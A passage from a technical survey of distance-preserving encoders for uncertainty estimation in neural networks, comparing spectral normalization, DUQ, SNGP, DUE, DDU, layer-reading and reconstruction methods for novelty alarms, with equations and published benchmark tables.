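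Convolutions are harder to constrain because the matrix for the whole operation is enormous. A common shortcut flattens the kernel into a small matrix and normalizes that instead. For example, a kernel that adds up three neighbouring pixels, with weights 1, 1 and 1, has a flattened norm of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, but on a uniformly bright row its output is three times its input. After the flattened norm is rescaled to 0.95, the convolution can still stretch a difference between inputs by a factor of about 1.65. In their 2021 paper on DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues compute the norm by power iteration for fully connected layers and $1 \times 1$ convolutions, but for larger kernels they use an approximation that can underestimate it.

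Batch normalization, which most image networks use to rescale each channel of activations, can also stretch distances. The same authors trained Wide ResNets without any constraint and found stretching factors of up to about 12, with factors above 1 in 95% of the channels. DUE therefore limits both the convolutions and the scaling weights of batch normalization, while SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, limits only the convolutions.

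### Whether the published coefficients meet the condition

A small $c$ pushes each block towards the identity and limits what the network can learn, but if $c$ is too large, the bound no longer holds. The supplement to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* recommends trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and taking the smallest value that preserves accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose their $c$ in a similar way.

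| Model | Coefficient | Which layers | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, Wide ResNet for images | 6 | Convolutions | No |
| SNGP, BERT for text | 0.95 | Only the layer after the transformer | No, because that layer has no shortcut connection |
| DUE, Wide ResNet for images | 3 | Convolutions and batch normalization | No |

A Wide ResNet block has two convolutions, so with a coefficient of 6 the Lipschitz constant of $g$ can reach 36. For BERT, Liu and colleagues left the transformer layers unconstrained because they judged that pretraining already preserved distances and that further constraints might do harm. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem does not support.

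SNGP breaks the bound in two more places before its output layer. For images, it multiplies the features by a random matrix that reduces them to 128 numbers. It also applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a feature vector and divides by its spread, so a vector and twice that vector give the same output. The supplement reports that performance is not sensitive to these settings, but keeping the guarantee requires leaving both out.

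Even with a coefficient below 1, an image encoder that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in cannot be bi-Lipschitz. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* and describe how to look for pairs of images that such an encoder merges. From any image, some small changes leave the features unchanged to first order. Taking 1,000 steps of size 0.01 in such directions, chosen afresh at each step, can move the image a distance of up to 10. Each step's effect on the features is on the order of $0.01^2$, so the total change is only about 0.1. Covering the same distance in smaller steps would reduce it further.

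Smith and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why the constraint may still help. When a ResNet reduces resolution by keeping only every second pixel of a feature map, it loses fine detail but preserves broad patterns of light and dark. If $g$ is a contraction (a below 1) and two images differ mainly in broad patterns, a residual block keeps a minimum distance between those patterns. For this to hold across a whole network, the difference must stay mainly broad at every layer before a loss of resolution. They have not proved that it does, and doubt that anyone can without further assumptions. The result is more relevant to novelty such as a large object in the wrong place than to novelty in fine texture. It doesn't cover coefficients of 3 or 6, though they suspect that their conditions are stricter than necessary.

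### DUQ: distances to class centres and a gradient penalty

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the 2020 method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, came before spectral normalization in this line of work. It replaces the classifier's last layer with one centre $e_c$ for each class, and scores class $c$ by

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2 n \sigma^2}\right).$$

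Here $W_c$ is a trainable matrix for the class, $n$ is the number of dimensions of the centre and $\sigma$ is a length scale. The score is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The model predicts the class with the highest score and treats the input as uncertain if that score is low. During training, each centre follows a slow moving average of its class's features.

To keep the encoder sensitive, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss,

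$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2,$$

which pushes the gradient of the summed scores towards length 1. The penalty is two-sided, so it discourages a gradient that is too small as well as one that is too large. On the two moons data, a one-sided penalty against large gradients left the model confident far from the data, and the two-sided penalty corrected this.

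At each input, the penalty constrains only the direction of that gradient. In the two-coordinate example, a sum of scores that changes only with $x_1$, at a slope of 1, incurs no penalty, even though the encoder has lost $x_2$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible and call their explanation speculative.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN house numbers as the novel one, DUQ reached an AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 86.1% without the penalty, 90.6% for an ordinary network and 93.3% for an ensemble of five. The penalty lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. With clothing as the familiar set and handwritten digits as the novel one, DUQ reached 95.5%, compared with 86.1% for an ensemble of five. DUQ without the penalty reached 94.8%, so most of that gain came from the class centres.

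Their way of choosing $\lambda$ for CIFAR-10 is useful for a builder with no examples of novelty. They picked the value at which the uncertainty best separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones on held-out familiar images. *probly* (2026), which documents a software library of uncertainty methods, lists DUQ with the same $\lambda$ of 0.5 and length scale of 0.1.

The main difficulty with the gradient penalty is training. One pass over the data took 103 seconds with the penalty, 27 without it and 21 for an ordinary network. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the penalty. However, Liu and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-100 to 78.5% accuracy. They add that in a residual block a gradient of exactly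 1 can push $g$ towards zero, leaving a block that does nothing. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's encoder with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

### SNGP: spectral normalization and a Gaussian-process output

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues combines a residual encoder under spectral normalization with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. An exact Gaussian process would need the correlations between all pairs of training inputs, which is too expensive for large data sets. SNGP instead computes $D = 1{,}024$ random cosines of the features,

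$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\big(-W_L h(x) + b_L\big),$$

with frozen Gaussian weights $W_L$ and frozen offsets $b_L$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. The score for class $k$ is $\Phi(x)^\top\beta_k$, and only the weights $\beta_k$ in this layer are trainable. The variance of that score is

$$\Phi(x)^\top \hat\Sigma_k\, \Phi(x), \qquad \hat\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_i \hat p_{i,k}(1 - \hat p_{i,k})\,\Phi(x_i)\Phi(x_i)^\top,$$

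where $\hat p_{i,k}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training input $i$.

Suppose 100 training inputs have the same features, each with a predicted probability of 0.5. The sum has a total weight of $100 \times 0.25 = 25$. The cosine vector of a new input whose features are at distance $r$ has correlation $e^{-r^2/2}$ with theirs, and the formula gives a variance of $1 - \tfrac{25}{26}e^{-r^2}$. This is 0.04 at distance 0, 0.65 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. The variance rises towards 1 as the features move away, which satisfies the first requirement.

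The main results are averages over ten training runs on CIFAR-10. The novelty columns report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of novel images in the test set, so they can't be compared with AUROC values.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | House numbers as novel | CIFAR-100 as novel | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
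| Spectral normalization only | 96.0 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian-process output only | 95.9 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP (both) | 95.9 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

Either change alone gave most of the improvement on house numbers, and together they beat the ensemble at a sixth of its running time. On the harder pair, the output layer mattered more than the normalization. SNGP was also tested on a text task closer to an alarm, where the system must tell whether a user's request belongs to any of 150 known services. Its AUROC was 96.9%, compared with 96.4% for the ensemble, 94.1% for the Gaussian-process output alone and 89.7% for ordinary BERT.

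### DUE: a Gaussian process whose uncertainty survives more data

The 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues identifies a fault in SNGP's output layer. A model with 1,024 fixed cosines has only 1,024 weights per class, and enough varied training data determines all of them almost exactly. The variance then goes to zero everywhere, even in regions with no data. In their one-dimensional test, SNGP was very uncertain in a gap between the training points after 1,000 examples. After a million examples drawn from the same distribution, it was as certain inside the gap as outside.

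Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) replaces the cosines with inducing points, a small set of trainable locations in feature space that summarize the training data. The kernel itself stays exact, so the model returns to its prior uncertainty away from the data however many examples it has. Training goes as follows:

1. Run a random sample of training inputs through the untrained encoder, and start the inducing points at the cluster centres of their features.
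2. Set the initial length scale to the average distance between those features.
3. At each step, apply spectral normalization, compute the Gaussian process's predictions, and update the encoder, the inducing points and the kernel together.

Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took only about 4% longer per pass than for an ordinary network.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested DUE on a task where it could defer its least certain cases to an expert. The model predicted how much an individual would benefit from a treatment, using about 750 records from a study of infant health, and they measured the error on the remaining cases. Deferring 10% of cases at random gave an error of 0.91, while deferring the same share by uncertainty gave 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 1.14 and 0.76. On a harder version with a population shift and half of the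 cases deferred, DUE's error fell from 1.63 with random deferral to 1.05 with deferral by uncertainty. This is direct evidence that the uncertainty identifies cases the model gets wrong, though the data set is small and its inputs are a short list of measurements, not images.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty: an ordinary classifier with a density on its features

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether DUQ and SNGP need their special output layers once the encoder is constrained. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. DDU measures novelty with the feature density used earlier to test for collapse, and ambiguity with the entropy of the classifier's output.

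An alarm needs to distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. In DUQ, an ambiguous image lands between two class centres and scores low for both, as an unfamiliar one does. In DDU, high density with high entropy means the image is familiar but ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues used several methods to choose training examples from a pool where ambiguous digits outnumbered clear ones sixty to one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 examples, while a classifier that used its own entropy to choose examples peaked at about 50%.

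The table collects AUROC figures from three of the papers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the novel one.

| Method | DUQ paper, ResNet-18 | DUE paper, Wide ResNet | DDU paper, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.6 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| DUQ | 92.7 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| SNGP | – | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| DUE | – | 95.8 | – |
| DDU | – | – | 97.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 93.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 |

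In each paper's column, the paper's own method beats the other single networks, and the older methods hardly improve on an ordinary Wide ResNet. In the DDU paper, DUQ and SNGP score slightly below the Wide ResNet. Part of DDU's advantage may come from measuring density directly on the features instead of through a probability.

The CVPR version of the DDU paper gives an AUROC on ImageNet-O of 71.3% with a ResNet-50 and 73.1% with a wider network, well above the 59.4% and 63.2% quoted earlier. An ensemble of three ResNet-50s reached at most 62.4%, and a VGG-16, which has no shortcut connections, reached only 54.3% with the same density method. The constrained encoder seems to help on these images too, but at 71% a novel image still ranks as less novel than a familiar one almost three times in ten.

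### SNGP's output layer is a frozen random feature map

SNGP's cosines have the same form as the Fourier target that Jeong and colleagues use for RND. To estimate uncertainty, SNGP fits a linear layer on top of the cosines and computes the variance of the layer's weights, while RND trains a predictor to copy the cosines and uses the predictor's error.

The link to randomized prior functions is even closer. Drawing the weights $\beta_k$ at random from a Gaussian, without training, gives a random function of the features, which can serve as the frozen part of one ensemble member. Zanger and colleagues observe the same of ordinary random networks, whose last layer is a linear model on random features and whose outputs follow a Gaussian process when the network is very wide. If every ensemble member is linear in the same cosines, the result of Osband and colleagues for linear models with Gaussian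 noise applies, and the spread of a large ensemble matches the variance that SNGP would compute for that regression problem. For classification, SNGP's formula is itself an approximation.

Because of this equivalence, the random-prior method can have the same fault as SNGP. If the trained part is linear in the same 1,024 cosines as the prior, enough varied data will make it cancel the prior everywhere, including in regions with no data. To avoid this, the trained part should be an ordinary small network, or the prior should use many more cosines than the data can determine.

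### A random prior on a constrained encoder

The pieces combine into the following procedure:

1. Build the encoder from residual blocks and apply spectral normalization to every layer inside $g$, including batch normalization. Choose the smallest coefficient that preserves accuracy on the task.
2. Train the encoder on the task, then freeze it. The novelty loss must not update the encoder, because the easiest way to make the target predictable is to give every input the same features.
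3. Compute the features $h(x_i)$ of the training inputs and the median distance between pairs of them. If the features need rescaling, divide them all by one common number. Scaling each feature separately changes the distances between them and can weaken the lower bound.
4. Set the bandwidth $\alpha$ to half the median distance, the starting point that Jeong and colleagues suggest for raw inputs, and draw random frequencies $\omega_j$ with standard deviation $1/\alpha$ and offsets $b_j$.
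5. For RND, use the targets $g_j(x) = \sqrt2\cos(\omega_j^\top h(x) + b_j)$ with at least 64 outputs, and train a predictor that reads $h(x)$ to copy them. The mean squared error is the novelty score.
6. For a randomized prior function, give member $k$ the frozen prior $p_k(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\sum_j \theta_{kj}\cos(\omega_j^\top h(x) + b_j)$ with Gaussian weights $\theta_{kj}$. Train its other part, also on $h(x)$, so that the sum fits the labels. The spread across members is the novelty score.

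If the encoder meets the condition of the theorem and the nearest training input is at least $\delta$ away, then

$$\lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert \ge (1-a)^n\,\delta \quad\text{for every training input } x_i.$$

The correlation between the random target's values at $x$ and at any training input is therefore at most $\exp\!\big(-(1-a)^{2n}\delta^2/2\alpha^2\big)$. With ten blocks, $a = 0.1$, $\delta = 9$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the features are at least 3.1 apart and the correlation is at most 0.11. With $a = 0.5$, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.009 and the upper bound on the correlation is practically 1, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

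If a new familiar input lies within a distance $r$ of its nearest training input, its features lie within $(1+a)^n r$ of that input's features. The theorem therefore guarantees that a novel input is farther from the training features than a familiar one only if $\delta/r$ exceeds the factor in the last column of the earlier table, which is 7.4 for $a = 0.1$ and ten blocks. The lower bound also applies to every difference between inputs, including those that don't affect the task, such as a change of lighting.

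Separating a novel input's feature from the training features does not guarantee a high score, because the predictor may still match the target there, as RND did in the middle of the ring. Even if the target's value at a novel input correlates only weakly with each training value, many training values together can determine it closely. The constraint rules out one cause of missed novelty, and only for an encoder that meets the theorem's condition, which the published image encoders do not. After building the alarm, the designer should therefore repeat the earlier check that compares feature distance with the novelty score on held-out novel inputs. If the check points to collapse despite the constraint, the layers that reduce resolution are a good place to look first.

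## How well distance-preserving encoders work, and what else keeps information

The bi-Lipschitz theorem assumes that every residual block adds a contraction, a function with Lipschitz constant below 1, to an exact copy of its input. Published image encoders use spectral normalization coefficients far too large to ensure this. Lowering the coefficients would not restore the guarantee, because these encoders also change the number of channels and reduce the resolution.

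### Where the proof stops

A block cannot add $x$ to $g(x)$ if the two have different numbers of channels. The usual fix puts a small trainable matrix $W$ on the shortcut, so that the block computes $Wx + g(x)$. If $g$ is $a$-Lipschitz, the triangle inequality now gives

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \ge \big(\sigma_{\min}(W) - a\big)\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$. Spectral normalization caps the largest singular value and does nothing for the smallest. If training leaves $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ at 0.3 and $a$ is 0.5, the factor is negative and the bound is empty. Padding the shortcut with extra channels of zeros avoids the problem, since the shortcut then still carries an exact copy of $x$.

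Lowering the resolution does more damage. Smith and colleagues treat every common downsampling layer as a full-resolution operation followed by decimation, which keeps, for example, only every second pixel. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 1 and −1 is a distance of 4 from a uniform row of 1s, but decimation turns both into 1, 1, 1, 1. A row with 1 in its left half and −1 in its right half is also 4 away from the uniform row, but after decimation the distance is still 2.8.

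After a network has halved the resolution twice, only patterns that take more than 8 pixels to repeat are sure to survive. Blurring a row of fine stripes before downsampling keeps it from looking like a bright row, but turns it into zeros, which makes it identical to a plain grey row.

Most image classifiers then average each channel over all positions, which discards everything except the mean. In a Wide ResNet of the usual size for CIFAR-10, this step turns 40,960 numbers into 640 features, which, as noted earlier, are too few to keep all images distinct. The feature map before averaging is large enough to hold all of the image's information. A designer who finds collapse in the averaged features can try attaching the random network to that feature map instead, though the predictor will then have many more inputs.

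### What survives the loss of resolution

The frequency analysis by Smith and colleagues rests on how each operation in a block treats the frequencies in an image:

1. A convolution strengthens or weakens each frequency but cannot turn one into another.
2. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, which multiplies the image by a mask of 0s and 1s. This spreads each frequency over others.
3. Suppose the difference between two images has at least as much power in the low band as in any other band of the same width. The spreading can then only reduce the low-frequency part of the difference.
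4. If $g$ is also a contraction, the block therefore keeps the minimum distance between broad patterns described earlier.

They checked the condition in step 3 and the contraction of $g$ on clothing images from FashionMNIST, using small Wide ResNets and 25 random seeds. The condition held for 86% of the inputs, but for only 18% to 54% of the feature maps inside the network. The contraction always held when the coefficient was below 1, and held at least 92% of the time in every block when the coefficient was 6.

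This supports their suspicion that the proof assumes more than it needs to. It is weaker support for the constraint, because a network without spectral normalization passed the same check at least 86% of the time in every block. Networks with large coefficients violated the condition early in training and then gradually came closer to satisfying it, and Smith and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their pairs also came from a single dataset, whereas an alarm depends on the distance between a novel image and the familiar ones.

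A version of the search for merged pairs described earlier takes less compute because it needs only one gradient per step. In a standard model, it found images whose broad patterns had changed a lot while their features hardly changed. When Smith and colleagues put a low-pass filter after every block, the search no longer found such pairs, but accuracy dropped heavily. The search works with any distribution of steps, so a builder can restrict it to the kind of change that matters for the task and run it on a finished encoder.

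Van Amersfoort, who led the work on DUQ and DUE, also co-wrote the paper criticizing the theory behind them. He and his co-authors still consider the constraint useful in practice, but the support for it now comes from experiments.

### Foreign datasets and the model's own mistakes

Most of those experiments measure whether a score separates one dataset from another. An alarm, however, should alert a human to inputs that the system gets wrong. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* tests how well DUQ, SNGP, DDU and several methods without a distance constraint detect such inputs. Its experiments use ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and evaluated on test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity.

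It also covered two sets of street scenes in which the network must label every pixel. Cityscapes-C applies the same corruptions to photographs. CARLA-C comes from a driving simulator, where the sun sinks step by step from overhead to just below the horizon and rain increases in four steps. All results are averages over five training runs.

The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The baselines are the entropy of an ordinary network's output, an ensemble, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at run time and compares several passes.

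| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | – | – | – |
| Reconstruction training | 79.0 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 79.4 | 75.0 | – | – |

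The study also reports the relative area under the lift curve, which measures how well a score sorts predictions by correctness. The calculation sorts the predictions from least to most uncertain, averages the accuracies of the first one, the first two and so on, and divides by the overall accuracy. Subtracting 1 gives zero for a random order, and the relative score is the result as a percentage of the best possible value. Four predictions in the order right, right, wrong, wrong have accuracies of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, which gives 0.58, the best possible value. The order right, wrong, right, wrong gives 0.33, or 57% of the best. On the simulated street scenes DDU scored −4%, so sorting by its density was slightly worse than a random order.

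The constraint did not reduce accuracy here. On clean CIFAR-10 images, DDU reached 88.4% and SNGP 90.3%, against 88.2% for the ordinary network. Both were also competitive at detecting inputs from other datasets. But DDU's uncertainty tracked its errors less well than entropy, which any classifier provides. SNGP did better than entropy on three of the four sets and almost the same on the simulator.

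The study's explanation is that SNGP takes its uncertainty from the predictions, while a density depends only on where the features lie, and much of the information in the features is irrelevant to whether the prediction is correct. This criticism only partly applies to DDU, which uses the classifier's entropy to measure ambiguity, so a test that scores the density alone against all errors omits half of the method. Still, an AUROC below 50 on street scenes at dusk is poor for a score that is supposed to rise as scenes become less familiar.

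The finding probably carries over to RND, whose score also depends on positions in feature space and not on the labels. The cosine priors of Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed the same pattern: they detected difficult novel inputs well, but their scores correlated only weakly with the size of the error. The spread of a randomized prior function or an epinet comes from predictions trained on the task, which makes these methods more like SNGP. That may be a reason to prefer them where the main risk is a familiar scene in bad conditions, though the study tested neither method.

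A further experiment varied the strength of each method's regularization on handwritten digits and then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. If preserving distances improves uncertainty, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty. Only reconstruction training showed a clear positive trend, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between its strength and the lift score. For DUQ the correlation was −0.83, so a heavier gradient penalty went with worse uncertainty. The trends for SNGP and DDU were weaker. The study's hypothesis is that pixel distance means little for images. However, the experiment used a small fully connected network with three hidden layers, while the constraint is meant for residual image encoders.

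DUQ also failed to converge on CIFAR-100 and on the street scenes. The study attributes this to the class centres, which become noisy with 100 classes and few images each, whereas earlier reports attributed such problems to the gradient penalty.

### Reading an earlier layer

On easier tasks, spectral normalization can be unnecessary. In the comparison of digits with clothing described earlier, Jimenez and Katzfuss found that a ResNet-18 separated the two with an AUROC of 99% with or without spectral normalization, which suggests that the separation was mostly due to the shortcut connections. Spectral normalization also made entropy worse at separating ambiguous digits from clear ones, lowering the AUROC from 97% to 84%.

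Their alternative leaves the trained network as it is and reads a layer that has not collapsed yet. They call this a probabilistic skip connection, and it works as follows:

1. At each layer, compute the within-class share of the feature variance, the measure of neural collapse introduced earlier.
2. At each layer, also classify held-out familiar images by the nearest class mean and record the accuracy.
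3. Among the layers with a share above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If its share is very close to 0.2, take the layers just before and just after the collapse and join them.
4. Compress the chosen activations, reducing channels and positions separately. Use the smallest size at which neither measure changes much.
5. Fit one Gaussian per class to the compressed features for the novelty score, and a linear classifier with uncertain weights for the predictions.

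Suppose five successive layers have within-class shares of 0.9, 0.6, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.05, and nearest-mean accuracies of 60%, 82%, 94%, 95% and 95%. The procedure picks the third layer. The fourth is slightly more accurate but has collapsed, and the second does not yet separate the classes well. The accuracy criterion is needed because the raw pixels would otherwise qualify, since they have not collapsed, even though they change whenever the lighting does.

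The clearest gain was VGG-16's rise from 93% to 100%, reported earlier, and the bi-Lipschitz argument does not apply to that network. The ResNet-18 had no room to improve. On CIFAR-10, adding the connection to a Wide ResNet changed its accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8% and reduced its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 2.3% to 0.5%. Spectral normalization only reduced that error to 2.2%.

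An alarm can take its novelty score from the earlier layer while the original network still produces the answers, which avoids even the small loss of accuracy. The layer choice relies on the within-class share, so it cannot rule out collapse on novel inputs. It also requires class labels, so a system without classes, such as a robot policy, would need a different measure of usefulness in step 2. The compression in step 4 can hide novelty in the same way as the principal component analysis discussed earlier.

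### Joining several layers

Instead of choosing one layer, a designer can join the features of several. With pooled features $h_2$ from an early layer and $h_4$ from a late one, the squared distance between two inputs is

$$\lVert h_2(x) - h_2(x')\rVert^2 + \lVert h_4(x) - h_4(x')\rVert^2,$$

so the joint distance is never smaller than the distance in either layer, and two inputs merge only if both layers merge them.

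When a distance combines features from two layers, the layer with the larger scale can dominate. Suppose familiar images typically lie 20 apart in the early layer and 1 apart in the late one. A novel object that differs from them by 20 in the early layer and 5 in the late one has a joint distance of 20.6, against 20.0 for a familiar pair, so the late layer's strong signal is almost lost. Dividing each layer's features by that layer's typical distance makes the joint distances 5.1 for the novel object and 1.4 for the familiar pair.

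Ray tested a design on CIFAR-10 that joins 128 features from the second stage of a ResNet-18 with 512 from the fourth. It compresses them to 512 numbers, scales the result to unit length, and measures the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the covariance of the features. The small classifier described earlier combines this distance with two other signals.

The published comparison with other methods favours the joined design by a wide margin, an average AUROC of 94.8% against 89.7% for the best competitor. The competitors differ from it in other ways too, though, so the fairer comparison changes only the layers:

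| Novel images | Last stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 89.9 | 91.6 |
| Selected CIFAR-100 classes | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| Random noise | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Average | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The early stage helped with images whose texture was unfamiliar but did not help with new kinds of objects. Each column is a single run, and the average for the two-stage version varied by about 0.9 points between seeds, so the one-point gain may be chance. Ray trained the compression to 512 numbers on the class labels along with the rest of the encoder, so the compression can discard information that the early stage kept. A random network that takes the two sets of features directly as input, after rescaling, avoids this problem.

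Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations, have a similar problem. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, so one corrupted node can disturb the scores of ordinary nodes nearby. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) compute each node's class scores from its own features alone and use its neighbours only afterwards. They combine three uncertainty scores with a soft maximum, so any one of them can raise the total. One score is for the node by itself, one is sensitive to disagreement among its neighbours, and one is for its cluster.

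A piecewise linear network's class scores can grow without limit as an input moves away from the data. Fuchsgruber and colleagues add a Gaussian term to counter this, and their method needs no retraining. On a citation network in which they replaced some nodes' features with random noise, it detected those nodes with an AUROC of 86.4%, against 25.7% for a plain score computed from the class outputs. An AUROC that far below 50% means the plain score usually rated the noise as more familiar than real papers. When whole classes were missing from training, the gain was much smaller, from 89.9% to 91.6%. The method was also weaker for nodes with few important links.

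### Training the encoder to reconstruct its input

In the two-coordinate example, training on the labels alone does not push an encoder to keep $x_2$, but adding a second training objective can. Postels and colleagues attach a decoder to one layer and train it to rebuild the input from that layer's activations, alongside the ordinary task, so the encoder must keep more information than the labels require. The decoder's size does not depend on the encoder's, so the extra computation can be modest, and the method does not need residual blocks.

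A short calculation shows what this can guarantee. Let $d$ be the decoder, let $K$ bound how much it stretches distances, and let $e(x) = \lVert d(h(x)) - x\rVert$ be its error on an input. Going from $x$ to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of $x'$, and then to $x'$ gives

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert \le e(x) + K\,\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert + e(x').$$

If both errors are small, distant inputs must have distant features. Training keeps $e$ small only on familiar inputs. Suppose an encoder keeps $x_1$ unchanged and clips $x_2$ to $[-1, 1]$. It can reconstruct all four training inputs perfectly, yet it gives the novel input $U = (1, 10)$ the same features as $(1, 1)$.

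The reconstruction error reveals the merge. The decoder returns (1, 1) for $U$, so $e(U)$ is 9, exactly the distance lost in the features. By the inequality, a novel input that merges with a familiar one cannot also reconstruct well. A designer can therefore keep the decoder after training and use its error as a second novelty signal alongside the random prior. However, this error again relies on pixel distance, which has the drawbacks noted earlier, and a decoder that must reconstruct the lighting makes the encoder keep information about it.

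The evidence for reconstruction training is mixed. In the rotated-digit experiment, it was the only method whose uncertainty clearly improved with more regularization. Across four datasets of corrupted photographs and street scenes, it tracked errors about as well as ordinary entropy on CIFAR-10-C and worse on the other three. The scores in those results came from a density on the features and did not use the decoder.

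Contrastive pretraining also pushes an encoder to keep information. The encoder learns to match altered copies of the same image and tell them apart from all other images, so the choice of alterations determines what the features may ignore. This method had the highest accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 in the comparison, 94.5%, after much longer training, and its density tracked errors about as well as entropy did. It needs large batches, which made it too computationally demanding for the street scenes.

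Invertible networks keep the most information because they cannot lose any before the final classification step. But an invertible map can still shrink a large difference to a tiny one, so invertibility alone does not keep features apart. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* excludes these networks because they restrict the architecture and often train unstably.

### From densities to random priors

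Nearly all these tests used a density, a Gaussian process or a distance as the novelty score. Ray's baselines include one random-prior method, an epinet on the last-layer features of an unconstrained ResNet-18. Ray scored it by how much its predictions disagreed over 20 draws of the random index, which the earlier epinet tests on foreign images had left out. The epinet's AUROC was higher than an ordinary network's on house numbers (87.8% against 85.9%) and the CIFAR-100 classes (84.7% against 82.7%), but lower on random noise (90.0% against 91.4%).

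The average gain of 0.8 points is small, comes from a single seed, and may partly reflect the epinet's higher accuracy on the familiar images (89.0% against 87.1%). At best, the result shows that disagreement over the index carries some signal on an ordinary encoder. It does not show how much more signal the disagreement would carry after any of the remedies.

A remedy that raises a density score may raise a random-prior score less, because the predictor can still overgeneralize on distant features. Designers should therefore compute both scores on held-out novel inputs before choosing a remedy.

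| Remedy | Retrain the encoder? | What it guarantees | What the tests support | Score in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Yes | A minimum feature distance, but only with contracting blocks and constant width and resolution | Better detection of foreign datasets in several tests, but weak tracking of errors when a density supplies the score | Gaussian process or density |
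| Low-pass filter after every block | Yes | A minimum distance between broad patterns, if the blocks also contract | No merged low-frequency pairs in a deliberate search, at a heavy cost in accuracy | None, only feature distances |
| Earlier layer | No | Protection against merging in later layers only | A clear gain for VGG-16 on digits against clothing, none for ResNet-18 | Density |
| Several layers joined | Not necessarily, though Ray did | A joint distance at least as large as in each layer | About one point in a single run, on foreign textures and noise | Distance to class means, with a small trained classifier |
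| Reconstruction training | Yes | No novel input can both merge with a familiar one and reconstruct well | Better tracking of errors on rotated digits, but not on photographs | Density |
| Contrastive pretraining | Yes | No minimum distance | High accuracy, and error tracking close to entropy | Density |

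## Why irrelevant changes raise the novelty score

Spectral normalization, earlier layers and reconstruction training all make an encoder keep more of its input, including details that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a robot clears cups from a table in front of a plain wall, and someone puts up striped wallpaper. A third of the pixels in the camera image change, but the cups, the table and the right movements stay the same. If the stripes raise the novelty score, the system calls a human to watch the robot pick up a cup the same way it did before.

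### Dissimilarity and regret

How much a situation differs from past ones is one question, and how much worse the system does in it is another. A framework from 2021 by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, gives each question its own function:

- The world state $w$ covers everything relevant, seen or unseen. The system receives only an observation $x = P(w)$, such as a camera image.
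- A dissimilarity function $D(w, w')$ returns a number, zero or greater, for how much two states differ. One version compares the world states and another compares the observations. Both depend on the task, and they can be zero for two distinct states that are identical as far as the task is concerned.
- A regret function $R(x, a) = \ell(x, a) - \ell(x, a^*)$ is the loss from the system's action $a$ minus the loss from the best action $a^*$.

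A new state $\check w$ is novel if it differs from every past state by more than a threshold,

$$\min_{w \in E} D(w, \check w) > \delta,$$

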